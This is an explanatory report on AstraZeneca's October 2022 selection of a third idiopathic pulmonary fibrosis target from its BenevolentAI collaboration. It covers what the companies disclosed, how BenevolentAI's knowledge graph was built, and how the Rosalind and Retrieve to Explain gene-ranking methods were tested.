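# AstraZeneca's third lung-fibrosis drug target from BenevolentAI: how it was found, selected and paid for

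## What AstraZeneca selected in October 2022

On 6 October 2022 BenevolentAI, a London company that uses artificial intelligence to look for new medicines, announced that the drug maker AstraZeneca had chosen two more drug targets from their joint research. One was for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a fatal scarring of the lungs, and the other was for chronic kidney disease (CKD), a gradual loss of kidney function. Each choice triggered a milestone payment, a sum due to BenevolentAI under their contract when a project reaches an agreed stage. Neither company disclosed the amounts, according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca takes home 2 more computer-generated drug targets from BenevolentAI*.

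The announcement brought the partnership's total to five targets, three of them for IPF. AstraZeneca decided to start its own drug discovery project on a target that the joint research had identified, a step that BenevolentAI calls portfolio entry. It did not acquire a drug. Such projects normally take years of chemistry and testing to produce a medicine that doctors can prescribe, and most never produce one.

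### The disease and the idea of a target

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The lung tissue stiffens and scars permanently, which makes breathing harder (BenevolentAI, 2021). Patients often need oxygen, and some need a lung transplant. Median survival is about three years. In October 2022, IPF had two approved drugs, both dating from 2014, according to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca taps two more targets from its AI partner*.

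Anne Phelan, BenevolentAI's chief scientific officer, said in the 2021 announcement that the mechanisms by which IPF progresses "remain elusive". Not knowing what drives a disease makes it hard for a drug company to choose which protein a drug should act on, because human DNA contains roughly 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins.

The protein that a company selects is the target, a molecule in the body that a drug acts on to change a disease. For example, BenevolentAI (2023) reported in its results for 2022 that it was developing a compound of its own, BEN-8744, for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. The compound is the drug, and the enzyme it blocks, PDE10, is the target. Researchers often call a target by the name of its gene, so "finding a target" and "finding a gene" frequently describe the same work.

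Press coverage has confused targets with drug candidates. Citeline's *AstraZeneca Reaps Fruit From BenevolentAI Deal* called the partnership's first kidney target its "first drug candidate". A drug candidate is a particular compound that a company considers good enough to prepare for trials in people, and AstraZeneca had selected only a target for such a compound. The phrase "AI-generated targets", from BenevolentAI's own headline in October 2022, can also mislead. The protein is already present in the body, and software can generate only the proposal that acting on it would help people with this disease.

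BenevolentAI also called both targets "novel". The word usually means that nobody has previously pursued the target for the disease in question, but companies apply it by different standards. It can mean that no published research connects the protein with the disease, or only that no competitor has a drug project on it, even if the protein is familiar from research on other illnesses. In October 2022, BenevolentAI did not specify its standard or name the gene, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

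### Who did what

On 30 April 2019, AstraZeneca announced the start of its collaboration with BenevolentAI on CKD and IPF (AstraZeneca, 2019). AstraZeneca contributed genomic, chemical and clinical data, along with its specialists in the two diseases. BenevolentAI contributed the Benevolent Platform, its software and data for proposing and assessing targets, along with a knowledge graph, which is a database of labelled relationships between entities such as genes and diseases. AstraZeneca said the companies were combining these resources because the biology underlying both diseases was poorly understood and progress required searching very large datasets.

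In outline, BenevolentAI loaded AstraZeneca's data into the knowledge graph, alongside material from scientific papers, patents, genetics, chemistry and clinical trials. Machine-learning models searched for connections between recorded facts and extrapolated to connections that nobody had recorded. Scientists from both companies then reviewed the results together and used them to form hypotheses about what drives the disease and which proteins might matter. The teams fed what they learned back into the platform, aiming to improve later predictions.

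People therefore made many choices between the software's output and the selection of a target. A record of the deal in the trade publication In Vivo, *BenevolentAI Announces Strategic Partnership with AstraZeneca; Two Targets Selected*, lists data science, machine learning, respiratory and cardiovascular research, and precision medicine among the fields that the joint teams combined. Maria Belvisi, then head of AstraZeneca's early respiratory and immunology research, described a similar mixture when the first IPF target entered the portfolio in 2021. She said the teams had used machine learning to combine the scientific literature with AstraZeneca's in-house experiments and find "previously unrecognised links". These descriptions are too general to show how much of a given target came from the model and how much from the people reading its output.

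AstraZeneca did the laboratory testing, at least for the targets where the companies said who did it. When the first kidney target was selected, BenevolentAI (2021) reported that its platform had predicted the target and that AstraZeneca had then confirmed it by experiment. It described the first IPF target in much the same way. In its half-year results for 2022, BenevolentAI again described the 2021 targets as validated in-house by AstraZeneca.

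The October 2022 announcement contains no statement that either of its two targets had been experimentally validated. Five months later, in its annual results, BenevolentAI described all five targets as "validated and selected for portfolio-entry by AstraZeneca". This is a first-hand statement that the third IPF target passed some laboratory test, but it covers the five targets together and gives no detail about any of them. Experimental validation here means evidence that altering the target changes some feature of the disease, for instance in cells grown in a dish, but it does not show that patients would benefit.

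In the October announcement, Joanna Shields, BenevolentAI's chief executive, called the new selections "repeated validation" of the company's platform, meaning that a large customer had again found the platform's output worth pursuing. That is a fair point in the company's favour, and probably the most solid one in the announcement, because AstraZeneca had its own scientists, had seen the data and had to pay. But it is evidence of a customer's judgement and does not show what AstraZeneca's experiments found.

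### Dating and counting the selections

The table gives the dates of announcements. AstraZeneca may have made its decisions somewhat earlier, but the companies did not publish those dates. BenevolentAI announced the heart failure target in May 2024 and, a month later, the target for systemic lupus erythematosus (lupus), a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues.

| Announced | Event | Targets so far | IPF targets so far |
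|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2019 | Collaboration begins, covering CKD and IPF | 0 | 0 |
| 27 January 2021 | AstraZeneca selects a first CKD target | 1 | 0 |
| 15 December 2021 | AstraZeneca selects a first IPF target | 2 | 1 |
| 13 January 2022 | The companies add heart failure and lupus | 2 | 1 |
| 17 May 2022 | AstraZeneca selects a second IPF target | 3 | 2 |
| 6 October 2022 | AstraZeneca selects a second CKD target and a third IPF target | 5 | 3 |
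| May 2024 | AstraZeneca selects a heart failure target | 6 | 3 |
| June 2024 | AstraZeneca selects a lupus target | 7 | 3 |

The targets are easy to misnumber because BenevolentAI counted its milestones across all diseases. BenevolentAI (2022) announced a "third milestone" in May 2022 for an IPF target. This was the third target overall but only the second for IPF, since the first had been for kidney disease. Two more targets followed on the same day in October, and BenevolentAI did not order them. The IPF target of the two was therefore the third for IPF and either the fourth or fifth overall.

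Some of the coverage added to the confusion. pharmaphorum's *AZ/BenevolentAI collab achieves AI-enabled further milestones*, published after the October announcement, gives the correct totals of two kidney targets and three IPF targets, but also quotes Belvisi welcoming "a second novel target for IPF". The quotation comes from the May announcement and refers to the earlier target. A reader relying on it alone would think October's target was the second. Inácio's *BenevolentAI Identifies New IPF Treatment Target for AstraZeneca*, written for people with pulmonary fibrosis, correctly calls October's target the third.

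BenevolentAI's financial reporting confirms that AstraZeneca selected one kidney target and one IPF target in October 2022. The company recorded three milestone payments for that year, one for a kidney target and two for IPF targets, which fits these two selections and the one IPF target selected in May. The two selections of 2021 bring the total to five. In December 2024, BenevolentAI stated that the collaboration had reached seven milestones, which matches the seven selections in the table. If each milestone was a selection, there was no unannounced fourth IPF target up to that point.

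BenevolentAI's *Annual report and consolidated financial statements* for 2021 gave 30 September 2022 as the end of the extended first collaboration, which covered kidney disease and IPF. The October announcement came six days later, so the third IPF target looks like a late product of that work. The heart failure and lupus targets came from a separate three-year agreement that had begun on 1 January 2022. No announcement or news report supports the January 2026 date sometimes given for the third IPF selection.

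### What the companies disclosed and what they withheld

The companies disclosed that AstraZeneca had selected a target for lung fibrosis, that the Benevolent Platform was used and that there was a payment, but almost nothing a scientist would want to know about the target itself. BenevolentAI added that it could earn further milestone payments, and royalties on sales, if AstraZeneca turned the target into a marketed drug.

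The largest gap is the target's identity, since neither company named the gene or protein. Without the name, outsiders cannot look up earlier research on it, whether other companies were working on it, or whether people born with an altered version of the gene have healthier or sicker lungs. The companies also did not indicate whether a drug should block the target or increase its activity. Companies ordinarily keep targets secret at this stage because naming one would show competitors where to look.

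The supporting data are also missing. In October, BenevolentAI listed the kinds of material in its knowledge graph (scientific literature, patents, genetics, chemistry and clinical trials), but it had given the same list, in the same order, for the previous IPF target in May. The list describes the platform and doesn't show which evidence pointed to this protein. There is also no account of which cells or tissues AstraZeneca used in the laboratory, how large an effect it saw, or how many other proposals it tested and dropped. The last number would matter a great deal for judging the software, because three selected targets would be impressive out of a handful of suggestions but much less so out of several hundred.

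In the announcement, Mene Pangalos, who led AstraZeneca's biopharmaceuticals research, said that the collaboration was helping to uncover "novel rare variants of complex diseases, such as IPF and CKD". In genetics, a rare variant is an uncommon difference in DNA, which researchers can use to find genes that cause disease, but "variants of complex diseases" could equally mean uncommon forms of an illness. Pangalos was also describing the collaboration as a whole, so his remark doesn't show that the third IPF target came from a genetic study.

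The type of drug that AstraZeneca planned is also unknown. Many drugs are small molecules, which can often be made into a pill. Others are antibodies, which are large proteins that usually have to be injected, or strands of genetic material that change how much of a protein a cell makes. The choice depends partly on the target's shape and where it sits in the body. A small molecule can't safely be assumed, because BenevolentAI reported that during 2022 it had extended its software to find targets better suited to "alternative modalities", meaning drug types other than small molecules.

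The May target was probably no further along than the October one, although BenevolentAI described them differently. It wrote of AstraZeneca's "drug development portfolio" in May and its "drug discovery portfolio" in October. Development usually refers to the later work of preparing a compound for human trials and running them. But in its results for the year, BenevolentAI placed all three targets of 2022 in the discovery portfolio, so the difference seems to be one of wording.

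The payment for the third IPF target was not disclosed. Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca collects 2nd pulmonary fibrosis target from BenevolentAI collaboration* reports that the payment for the second was undisclosed too. BenevolentAI's accounts show only that the third payment was below £10.6 million, the company's total revenue for 2022, and it was most likely far below that. The revenue all came from collaborations and included the year's three milestone payments, for which the company gave no separate figure. Revenue had been £4.6 million in 2021, and the company attributed most of the increase to the new agreement on heart failure and lupus and the one-year extension of the original work.

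## Collecting the biomedical evidence in a knowledge graph

The evidence behind the third IPF target is secret, but BenevolentAI's scientists have published a detailed account of how they built a knowledge graph for finding targets. *Preclinical validation of therapeutic targets predicted by tensor factorization on heterogeneous graphs* (Paliwal, de Giorgio and colleagues, 2020) describes the graph and Rosalind, a BenevolentAI system that learns from the graph to rank genes as possible targets for a disease. The paper came out a year and a half into the AstraZeneca collaboration and almost two years before the October 2022 selection, and AstraZeneca's project may have used a different version of the graph.

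The graph consists of edges, each joining two entities by a labelled relationship. For example, an edge labelled "acts on" can join a compound to a protein. Rosalind's graph had 11 types of relationship and five types of entity: genes, diseases, compounds, biological processes and pathways (chains of molecules that act on one another).

### Gathering the sources and matching the names

Much of the material came from databases curated by specialists. ChEMBL, for example, records which compounds act on which proteins, and the GWAS Catalog lists genetic differences that are more common in people with a given disease. The team accepted a compound's link to a protein only if the compound scored at least 7 on ChEMBL's potency scale. On this logarithmic scale, a score of 7 means that the compound works at a concentration of 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, and each further point lowers that concentration tenfold.

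The other large source was text. Paliwal and colleagues used 29 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, along with 1.5 million free full-text articles and 4.1 million that the company had licensed from publishers. They merged duplicates so that a paper present both as an abstract and in full would not count as two pieces of evidence. One of the publishers was probably Springer Nature, whose case study *How BenevolentAI Uses Springer Nature's Journal Content* dates the supply of its journals to 2018 and also mentions patents, clinical trials and partners' data. By April 2023 the company was using more than 85 sources, including health records and genetic data from patients whose identities had been masked, according to a post by one of its directors, *The Benevolent Platform™ augments scientific ingenuity with AI* (Taddei, 2023).

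These sources use different names for the same thing. One paper uses "idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis", another "IPF" and an older British one "cryptogenic fibrosing alveolitis". Unless the software treats these as one disease, it will split the evidence across three entries. Paliwal and colleagues therefore gave each of 19,197 human genes a single identifier and took synonyms from three more databases. For diseases, they started with one medical vocabulary and merged five other sources into it to get a list of 9,972 diseases.

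### From a sentence to a stored relationship

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "CAT suppresses idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in mice". The finding is invented, but CAT is the symbol of a real gene, which carries the instructions for the enzyme catalase.

The software first looks for names by comparing the words with its dictionaries. It tags "CAT" as the gene and "idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis" as the disease, and replaces both with their identifiers. It then determines whether the sentence connects them. For links between genes and diseases, BenevolentAI used a machine-learning program it called Encode-Attend-Tag. The program learned by distant supervision, which treats sentences that mention a gene and a disease already known to be linked as likely examples of how authors express such a link, so nobody has to label each training sentence by hand.

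The program gives each gene–disease link a confidence score between 0 and 1. Paliwal and colleagues kept only links that scored 0.95 or higher, which were the top 15%, or about 300,000 edges. If the link in the invented sentence met this threshold, the graph would gain an edge between CAT and IPF labelled "biological association".

That edge contains much less than the sentence did. It omits "in mice" and "suppresses", although a drug maker would need to know whether to block the enzyme or boost it. It also omits the score, because Rosalind's edges are recorded only as 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. A scientist can recover the lost detail only by going back to the paper. BenevolentAI's main graph made this possible by recording the source of each relationship. *Repurposing Vandetanib plus Everolimus* (Carvalho, Richardson and colleagues, 2021), a study of a childhood brain tumour, calls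 these relationships "provenanced".

The sentence "CAT does not suppress idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in mice" contains the same names and verb as the version without "not". Software that looks only for those words would store the same edge for both, so it would count evidence against the gene as evidence for it. A trained program may learn to notice "not", but distant supervision doesn't teach this well because it labels a sentence by the pair of names it mentions, not by its meaning.

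Ambiguous names cause a different problem, because a finding can be attached to the wrong entity. CAT is an enzyme, but in lung research it is also the COPD Assessment Test, a questionnaire about breathing symptoms. If a paper reports that "CAT predicted survival in IPF" and means the questionnaire, dictionary matching could link the enzyme to survival instead. A strict confidence threshold offers little protection against this error, since the sentence does state a link and only the entity is misidentified.

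BenevolentAI also extracted relationships with two rule-based methods. One looked for a subject and an object joined by a verb from a fixed list. The other used only article titles, and kept a title if it named a gene and a disease and included a word that suggested treatment. Paliwal and colleagues give the title "Adiponectin inhibits hyperlipidemia-induced platelet aggregation via attenuating oxidative/nitrative stress" as an example, from which the rules produced an edge between the adiponectin gene and "Blood Platelet Disorders". That is a generous reading, because the title describes platelets clumping together when there is too much fat in the blood and names no platelet disorder. Edges like this one mattered more than most because the team also used them, together with database entries, as the correct answers when testing Rosalind's predictions.

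Errors can also spread from one edge to another. The team inferred the graph's 348,001 edges between diseases and pathways by combining the genes in each pathway with the gene–disease links extracted from text. A false link between CAT and IPF could help create false links between IPF and the pathways that contain CAT. Because the team required at least two of a pathway's genes to be associated with the disease, one false gene link could not create a pathway link by itself, but two could.

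The graph has to be updated as new papers appear. In January 2020 it contained little about coronaviruses, so BenevolentAI's scientists used the subject–verb–object rules to add about 40,000 relationships from recent papers. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes how they then checked the result by finding which human proteins had the most relationships with the virus. ACE2, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells, came first. This suggested that the new material was relevant, but the check could not show how many of the 40,000 relationships were correct.

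### What AstraZeneca's data added

Any company willing to pay for the licences could use all the data described so far, but not AstraZeneca's genomic, chemical and clinical data. Neither company described those data sets, so their value for IPF can only be inferred from what such data usually contain.

Genomic data can show which genetic differences are more common in patients. This helps researchers find causes, because people inherit their DNA before they fall ill, whereas a protein that is abundant in a scarred lung may be a result of the scarring. Chemical data show which compounds act on a protein, including compounds the company never wrote about, and so help researchers judge whether a drug is feasible. Clinical data connect these molecular facts with what happened to patients, such as how quickly they got worse or how they responded to a treatment.

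Drug companies also hold many results that go unpublished because the experiments failed. Paliwal and colleagues had trouble finding such results. Their model treated every gene–disease pair without a recorded link as a negative example, even though most of those pairs had never been studied. They thought real negatives could improve its predictions. The companies have not disclosed whether AstraZeneca supplied its failed results. If it did, those results may have been among its most useful contributions.

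The teams also fed their results back into the platform, though BenevolentAI gave no examples when it mentioned this in October 2022. One likely example is a laboratory result showing whether switching off a proposed gene reduced scarring in lung cells. *VitaGraph* (2025), a paper on a public graph for drug research, describes adding predicted links to the graph only after experiments have confirmed them. Adding them earlier would train a model on its own unconfirmed predictions.

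If results from work on the first two IPF targets helped shape the search for the third, the three selections are not independent tests of the software. Some of the credit for the third would then belong to AstraZeneca's experiments on the first two.

### Choosing what to let in

*Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team* (2025) describes a graph built from 13 public databases, which physicians and pharmacists reviewed by hand to remove conflicting associations. This gives a cleaner graph, but curation is slow and covers some subjects thinly, and Smith and colleagues give gaps in the curated databases as the reason for extracting facts from text. Removing conflicts can also discard valid evidence in a disease like IPF, where researchers don't agree on what drives the scarring. Two contradictory results may both be sound, for example because they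 come from different cells or different stages of the disease. BenevolentAI preferred to keep such evidence. Rosalind could treat each source as its own type of relationship and so include both confirming and conflicting reports, and in 2022 the company was working with a Stanford group on detecting and judging contradictions in the literature.

Databases also have problems. Paliwal and colleagues point out that KEGG, a widely used database, has a single label for all gene–disease associations, from those based on human genetic evidence to those based on an effect in a disease model.

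The 0.95 threshold favoured precision over breadth. A strict threshold makes most sense for a graph that feeds a model directly, as Rosalind's did, because nobody reads the individual edges. It can exclude too much for scientists exploring a disease, since the first report of a new mechanism may be a single awkward sentence with a low score. BenevolentAI's tool for viewing networks of interacting proteins let users raise the standard when everything seemed to connect with everything else, and lower it when too many proteins had no connections.

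Some facts in the graph may hold in other tissues but not in the lung. Paliwal and colleagues warn that databases of protein interactions often ignore the type of tissue, so two proteins may have an edge because they interact in liver cells, even if they never meet in the lung. A general graph is still useful because scarring also occurs in the kidney, the other organ in the original collaboration, and a finding there might suggest something about IPF. But somebody has to add the lung-specific evidence, or filter the proposals for genes that are active in the right cells. Data from patients with the disease can help with both. BenevolentAI's *Interim results for the six months ended 30 June 2022* (2022) attribute the graph's recent growth mainly to patient-level data and to better recall, meaning that the software was finding more of the facts present in the text. The company did not disclose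 how much of the new patient data concerned IPF.

Taddei notes that biomedical papers concentrate on a small number of diseases of interest to rich countries, and that patient databases contain mostly people of European descent. More data will not correct these imbalances. The company gave less weight to over-represented material. Over-representation is also a problem when a model ranks well-studied genes.

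### Two incompatible descriptions of the graph

BenevolentAI's scientists have published very different figures for how much of the graph comes from papers. Smith and colleagues reported that nearly 20% of relationships came "from literature alone", while Carvalho and colleagues reported that 95% of 1.2 billion relationships were extracted from "unstructured data (i.e., scientific literature)". The table's total for Rosalind is the sum of the separate counts in the paper.

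| Description | Published | Relationships | Share from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paliwal and colleagues | October 2020 | about 2.6 million | about 20% |
| Smith and colleagues | July 2021 | no total | nearly 20% |
| Carvalho and colleagues | September 2021 | 1.2 billion | 95% |

The gap much more likely comes from a difference in what the papers counted. Dates do not explain it, because the two papers of 2021 came out two months apart and Daniel Smith and Peter Richardson of BenevolentAI helped write both. The 20% figure fits Rosalind's graph, where a link between a gene and a disease is one edge however many papers report it. The larger figure looks like a count of individual statements. Carvalho and colleagues describe a graph with more than 40 million documents, so 1.2 billion relationships would be about 30 per document, a believable number for software to extract from a scientific text.

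A count of 1.2 billion different facts is much harder to believe. Carvalho and colleagues list four kinds of relationship: gene–disease, gene–drug, drug–disease and gene–gene. Rosalind's graph has enough genes, diseases and compounds for only about 8 billion such pairs. A graph with 1.2 billion different facts would have to connect about one in seven of them, far more than are connected in real biology. The larger graph may have had more entities than Rosalind's, which would weaken this argument somewhat.

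The word "alone" may also explain some of the difference. A relationship found both in a database and in a thousand papers doesn't come from the literature alone, but it could still add a thousand statements to the other count. None of the papers reconciles the figures, so this explanation is an inference.

The company's other figures are no easier to compare. In 2018, Citeline's *BenevolentAI Scoops $115M For AI Drug Development* reported "over 500 billion" facts, about 400 times the total published three years later. In its interim results for 2022, the company said that 46% was proprietary, but did not make clear whether it meant 46% of the graph, of its recent growth or of the text-mined part. BenevolentAI published no figure for how much the graph contained about lung fibrosis, and these totals are a poor guide to it.

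### AstraZeneca's own graph

AstraZeneca also built its own knowledge graph, the Biological Insights Knowledge Graph (BIKG). According to *Knowledge Graphs for Indication Expansion*, a study by another team, BIKG combines internal data with public databases, including ChEMBL, and with information that software extracted from papers in PubMed. BenevolentAI built its graph in much the same way. In *Biological Insights*, a talk about the project, Nikolov gives two uses for BIKG: finding genes that make cells resistant to a drug, and finding new uses for existing drugs.

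BIKG appears to have been separate from the collaboration. In the announcements of April 2019 and October 2022, the companies described combining AstraZeneca's data with BenevolentAI's graph and did not mention BIKG. AstraZeneca's scientists may still have checked BenevolentAI's proposals against BIKG before choosing one, which would have been easy. Agreement between the two graphs would have been weaker support than agreement between independent sources, because both graphs drew on ChEMBL and PubMed and could have contained the same mistakes.

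## Ranking genes as possible targets

A knowledge graph contains only what people have already recorded. To propose a new target for IPF, BenevolentAI had to estimate which missing relationships were probably true, a task computer scientists call link prediction. In practice, this means scoring every human gene for its likely relevance to the disease and ranking the genes by score. The order matters because a laboratory can test perhaps a few dozen of the roughly 20,000 genes.

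BenevolentAI has published two ranking methods in detail. Rosalind, from 2020, works on the graph, and Carvalho and colleagues named it in 2021 as one of the algorithms in the Benevolent Platform. It was available before AstraZeneca chose the third IPF target, but neither company has disclosed whether Rosalind ranked that gene. Retrieve to Explain, which ranks genes from sentences in scientific papers, was published in 2024, after the target was selected. Both are small models from an earlier period of AI, but they matter here because BenevolentAI described how they work and published their errors as well as their successes.

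### How Rosalind scores a missing link

Rosalind represents each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Paliwal and colleagues give the example (rheumatoid arthritis, therapeutic drug target, interleukin 6 receptor), which means that the receptor is a drug target in that disease. All possible triples form a three-dimensional table, called a tensor, with entities along two sides and relations along the third. A cell contains 1 if the graph has that triple and 0 if it doesn't. Rosalind's tensor has more than a trillion cells, nearly all of them 0.

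Tensor factorization replaces this table with a list of numbers for each entity and each relation, called an embedding. A scoring function combines three embeddings into one number, which should be high if the triple is true. Rosalind uses a function called ComplEx:

φ(s, r, o) = Re(Σⱼ lᵣⱼ eₛⱼ ēₒⱼ)

Here eₛ and eₒ are the embeddings of the subject and object, and lᵣ is the embedding of the relation. Each has 200 positions, numbered by j. The function multiplies the three entries at each position and adds the 200 products. The entries are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and "Re" keeps only the real part of the total. The bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part of each entry in the object's embedding.

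Because of that reversal, a triple's score depends on its order. One protein can regulate another without the second regulating the first, so a model of biology needs to be able to score the two statements differently. DistMult, an alternative function the team also tested, gives both orders the same score.

Training starts from random embeddings. For each true triple, the program draws five random triples with the right types of entity, for instance by pairing rheumatoid arthritis with a different gene, and treats them as false. It then adjusts the embeddings to raise the true triple's score and lower the scores of the false ones. Paliwal and colleagues showed the program equal numbers of examples of every relation, so the fairly rare therapeutic relationship counted as much as the common ones. Training took about nine hours on an ordinary four-core processor.

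An undiscovered IPF target also counts as false, but Rosalind can still rank it highly if the rest of the graph outweighs that label. Random sampling rarely pairs a given gene with a given disease, while the gene's recorded interactions and pathways influence its embedding throughout training.

### A worked example

The calculation is easier to follow with one complex number per embedding in place of 200, which means two ordinary numbers. Suppose training has given IPF the embedding (2, 1) and the therapeutic relationship the embedding (1, 1). Genes A, B and C are invented, as are all the numbers. If s stands for the disease, r for the relation and g for the gene, the ComplEx formula becomes:

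score = s₁r₁g₁ + s₂r₁g₂ + s₁r₂g₂ − s₂r₂g₁

| Gene | Embedding | Calculation | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 − 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B | (3, 0) | 6 + 0 + 0 − 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | (1, −1) | 2 − 1 − 2 − 1 | −2 | 3 |

With these values for IPF and the relation, the score simplifies to g₁ + 3g₂, so a gene ranks well mainly when its second number is large.

Suppose the graph records a therapeutic link between gene B and IPF. Training will raise B's score, perhaps by moving its embedding from (3, 0) to (3.1, 0.3), which scores 4. It will also adjust IPF's embedding, which changes the scores of A and C. Training adjusts the embeddings in this way for every fact in the graph. If gene A interacts with the same proteins as several known fibrosis genes, training tends to give it an embedding like theirs, so it can reach the top of the list even if no paper has connected it with IPF.

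Swapping gene A and IPF in the formula gives a score of 1 instead of 7 because of the reversed sign. None of the numbers stands for inflammation or anything else a biologist could check, and Paliwal and colleagues list this lack of a rationale among the main weaknesses of the approach.

### How many links Rosalind found

Researchers usually test link prediction by hiding some known links, training the model on the rest and counting how many of the hidden links it ranks highly. Paliwal and colleagues mainly used recall at 200, the share of hidden links whose gene ranks in the top 200 for its disease. A random ordering would score about 1%.

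Rosalind's recall at 200 was 61.5% across 198 diseases. Open Targets, a public platform that combines genetic and other evidence on drug targets, scored 43.0%, and four other published methods scored between 10.6% and 21.9%. Some of the other systems did not cover all the diseases, so the team scaled up their scores to compensate. The methods ranked in the same order on the 40 diseases that all of them covered.

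Other systems may have had some of the hidden links in their training data, which would have helped them. But the comparison also favoured Rosalind, because the correct answers came from BenevolentAI's graph, including links that its software had extracted from article titles, and Open Targets was not designed to reproduce that list. Rosalind's lead is large enough to suggest a real advantage, but its exact size is not very meaningful.

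ComplEx contributed only a small part of this. With the same data, the oldest alternative scoring function reached 64% and ComplEx 65.3%. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen positions in the embeddings to zero during training, made a much bigger difference. Without it, recall fell from 65.6% to 49.1%. Rosalind has about 49 adjustable numbers for every fact in its graph, so it can easily memorise the facts, and dropout forces it to rely on broader patterns.

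Hiding known links is a weak test of discovery, because the remaining data may include later papers that depend on the hidden finding. The team also trained Rosalind only on facts dated up to 2005 and tested it on links that first appeared between 2006 and 2019. It placed 23.9% of them in the top 200. Some of the drop from 61.5% comes from having less data, since the team could date only about 800,000 edges, but the lower figure is a better guide to how such a model performs on future discoveries. Recall also halved after the first five years, so Rosalind predicted near-term discoveries better than later ones.

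Papers published between 2006 and 2010 linked 73 more genes with rheumatoid arthritis. The version trained on data up to 2005 ranked 8 of them in its top 500. Seven of the eight had no earlier published link with arthritis, so they were real predictions.

### Testing the arthritis predictions in cells

Paliwal and colleagues then tested new predictions for rheumatoid arthritis in the laboratory. They used fibroblast-like synoviocytes, cells that multiply in patients' joints and release cytokines, which are signalling proteins that attract inflammatory cells. Drugs that calm these cells might help the roughly 40% of patients who don't respond to the best existing treatment.

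Experts started with Rosalind's top 600 genes and removed those that seemed biologically implausible or unsafe as targets, or that were active in too many tissues. They also required each remaining gene to have a compound for sale that bound its protein strongly. This left 55 genes, each with one compound.

The team treated cells from one patient with each compound at three concentrations and then provoked the cells with either TNFα, a protein that drives inflammation in arthritis, or a synthetic molecule that imitates a viral infection. It measured the release of six cytokines. The team dropped 25 of the 55 compounds because they showed signs of toxicity at the highest concentration. A gene counted as a final hit if its compound at least halved the release of two or more cytokines at both lower concentrations and after both kinds of provocation.

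The five genes that passed were MYLK, BDKRB2, AGTR2, FGFR2 and RPS6KA3. The team found no published laboratory evidence that MYLK has an effect in rheumatoid arthritis, while the other four had a few earlier links with the disease. The hits reduced cytokines about as much as compounds against well-established arthritis targets had in an earlier study with similar methods.

Five hits out of 55 is a success rate of 9%. The paper compares this with 1% in two other searches for arthritis treatments, but those searches used different methods and started from different lists. A better comparison would have used a second group of genes, chosen without Rosalind and put through the same expert filters and test. The experiment had no such group, so it's unclear how much of the 9% came from the ranking and how much from the experts. The experiment also tested compounds instead of altering the genes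 directly, and a compound that calms a cell may do so by acting on some other protein.

The result is still encouraging because Rosalind's list contained at least one gene that had been overlooked for arthritis, and a compound targeting it had a clear effect on patients' cells. For an IPF target, the equivalent evidence would come from lung cells.

### Ranking genes from sentences

Rosalind gives a scientist a score without explaining it. *Retrieve to Explain* (Patel, Brayne and colleagues, 2024) describes a BenevolentAI method that doesn't use the graph and shows which sentences produced each score. Its models have about 12 million adjustable numbers in total, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and took about a week to train on a single graphics chip.

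The user enters a sentence with a gap where the gene's name would go, such as "… is a promising drug target for the treatment of osteoporosis". For each of 19,176 genes, the software searches 160 million sentences from scientific papers for the 64 about that gene that are most similar to the query, and hides the gene's name in them. A second model takes the query and these 64 sentences and estimates how likely they are to be about the same gene. The software then ranks the genes by this estimate.

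Patel and colleagues trained the second model on real sentences with the gene's name removed. Half the time they paired a sentence with evidence about the correct gene, and half the time with evidence about a random one. So the model learned which gene a scientific author would plausibly be writing about. It was not trained on drug trial results, so its usefulness for choosing targets depends on the literature containing early signs of what will work.

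To explain a score, the method calculates a Shapley value for each sentence. It adds the 64 sentences one at a time, in many random orders, and averages how much each sentence changes the score. The values add up to the difference between the final score and the score with no evidence. For the gene CD6 in rheumatoid arthritis, the most influential evidence was indirect and concerned CD6's role in processes central to the disease.

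A scientist who can see the sentences can also catch mistakes. For the gene MAP3K1 in chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia, the model gave a large positive value to a sentence about a possible treatment for "CML", which stands for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a different disease. The team had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, check the 20,000 most influential sentences. Removing those it marked as irrelevant improved predictions slightly.

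The hardest test was to predict which targets would succeed in clinical trials. Patel and colleagues collected 5,671 gene-disease pairs that companies had tested in patients, and 1,449 of these had succeeded. They gave the model only papers from before 2005 and excluded drugs whose development had begun before then. They scored its rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

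| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Genetic evidence, by the standard industry approach | 0.545 |
| How often papers mention the gene | 0.561 |
| Retrieve to Explain, genetic evidence only | 0.579 |
| Average similarity of the gene's sentences to the query | 0.623 |
| Language model that retrieves no evidence | 0.630 |
| Retrieve to Explain, papers only | 0.632 |
| Retrieve to Explain, papers and genetics | 0.633 |
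| The same, after GPT-4 removed irrelevant sentences | 0.638 |

Retrieve to Explain clearly beat the genetic approach that many drug companies use. One reason is that genetic data are missing for many diseases, but it also did better on diseases that have them, scoring 0.643 against 0.588. It was as accurate as the language model without retrieved evidence, so its advantage over that model is that it explains its rankings.

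An AUROC of 0.63 is still low. It means that, given one target that later succeeded and one that failed, the model would rank the successful one higher about 63% of the time. Some of the recorded failures may not reflect a bad target, because companies also drop projects for commercial reasons or after testing a poor compound. Counting these as target failures probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it is.

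The explanations also need checking, because a sentence can have a high Shapley value, meaning that it influenced the score, without being good evidence. In the trial test, GPT-4's judgements of which sentences were relevant agreed only moderately with the Shapley values, and a human expert agreed with GPT-4 on 82% of a sample.

### Favouring well-studied genes

Scientists study some genes far more than others, and a ranking can easily reproduce that imbalance. A much-studied gene has more edges in a graph and more sentences in a literature search, so a model has more chances to connect it with any disease. Standard tests don't reveal this bias because their correct answers come from the same literature. In the trial test above, counting how often papers mentioned each gene did better than the genetic evidence.

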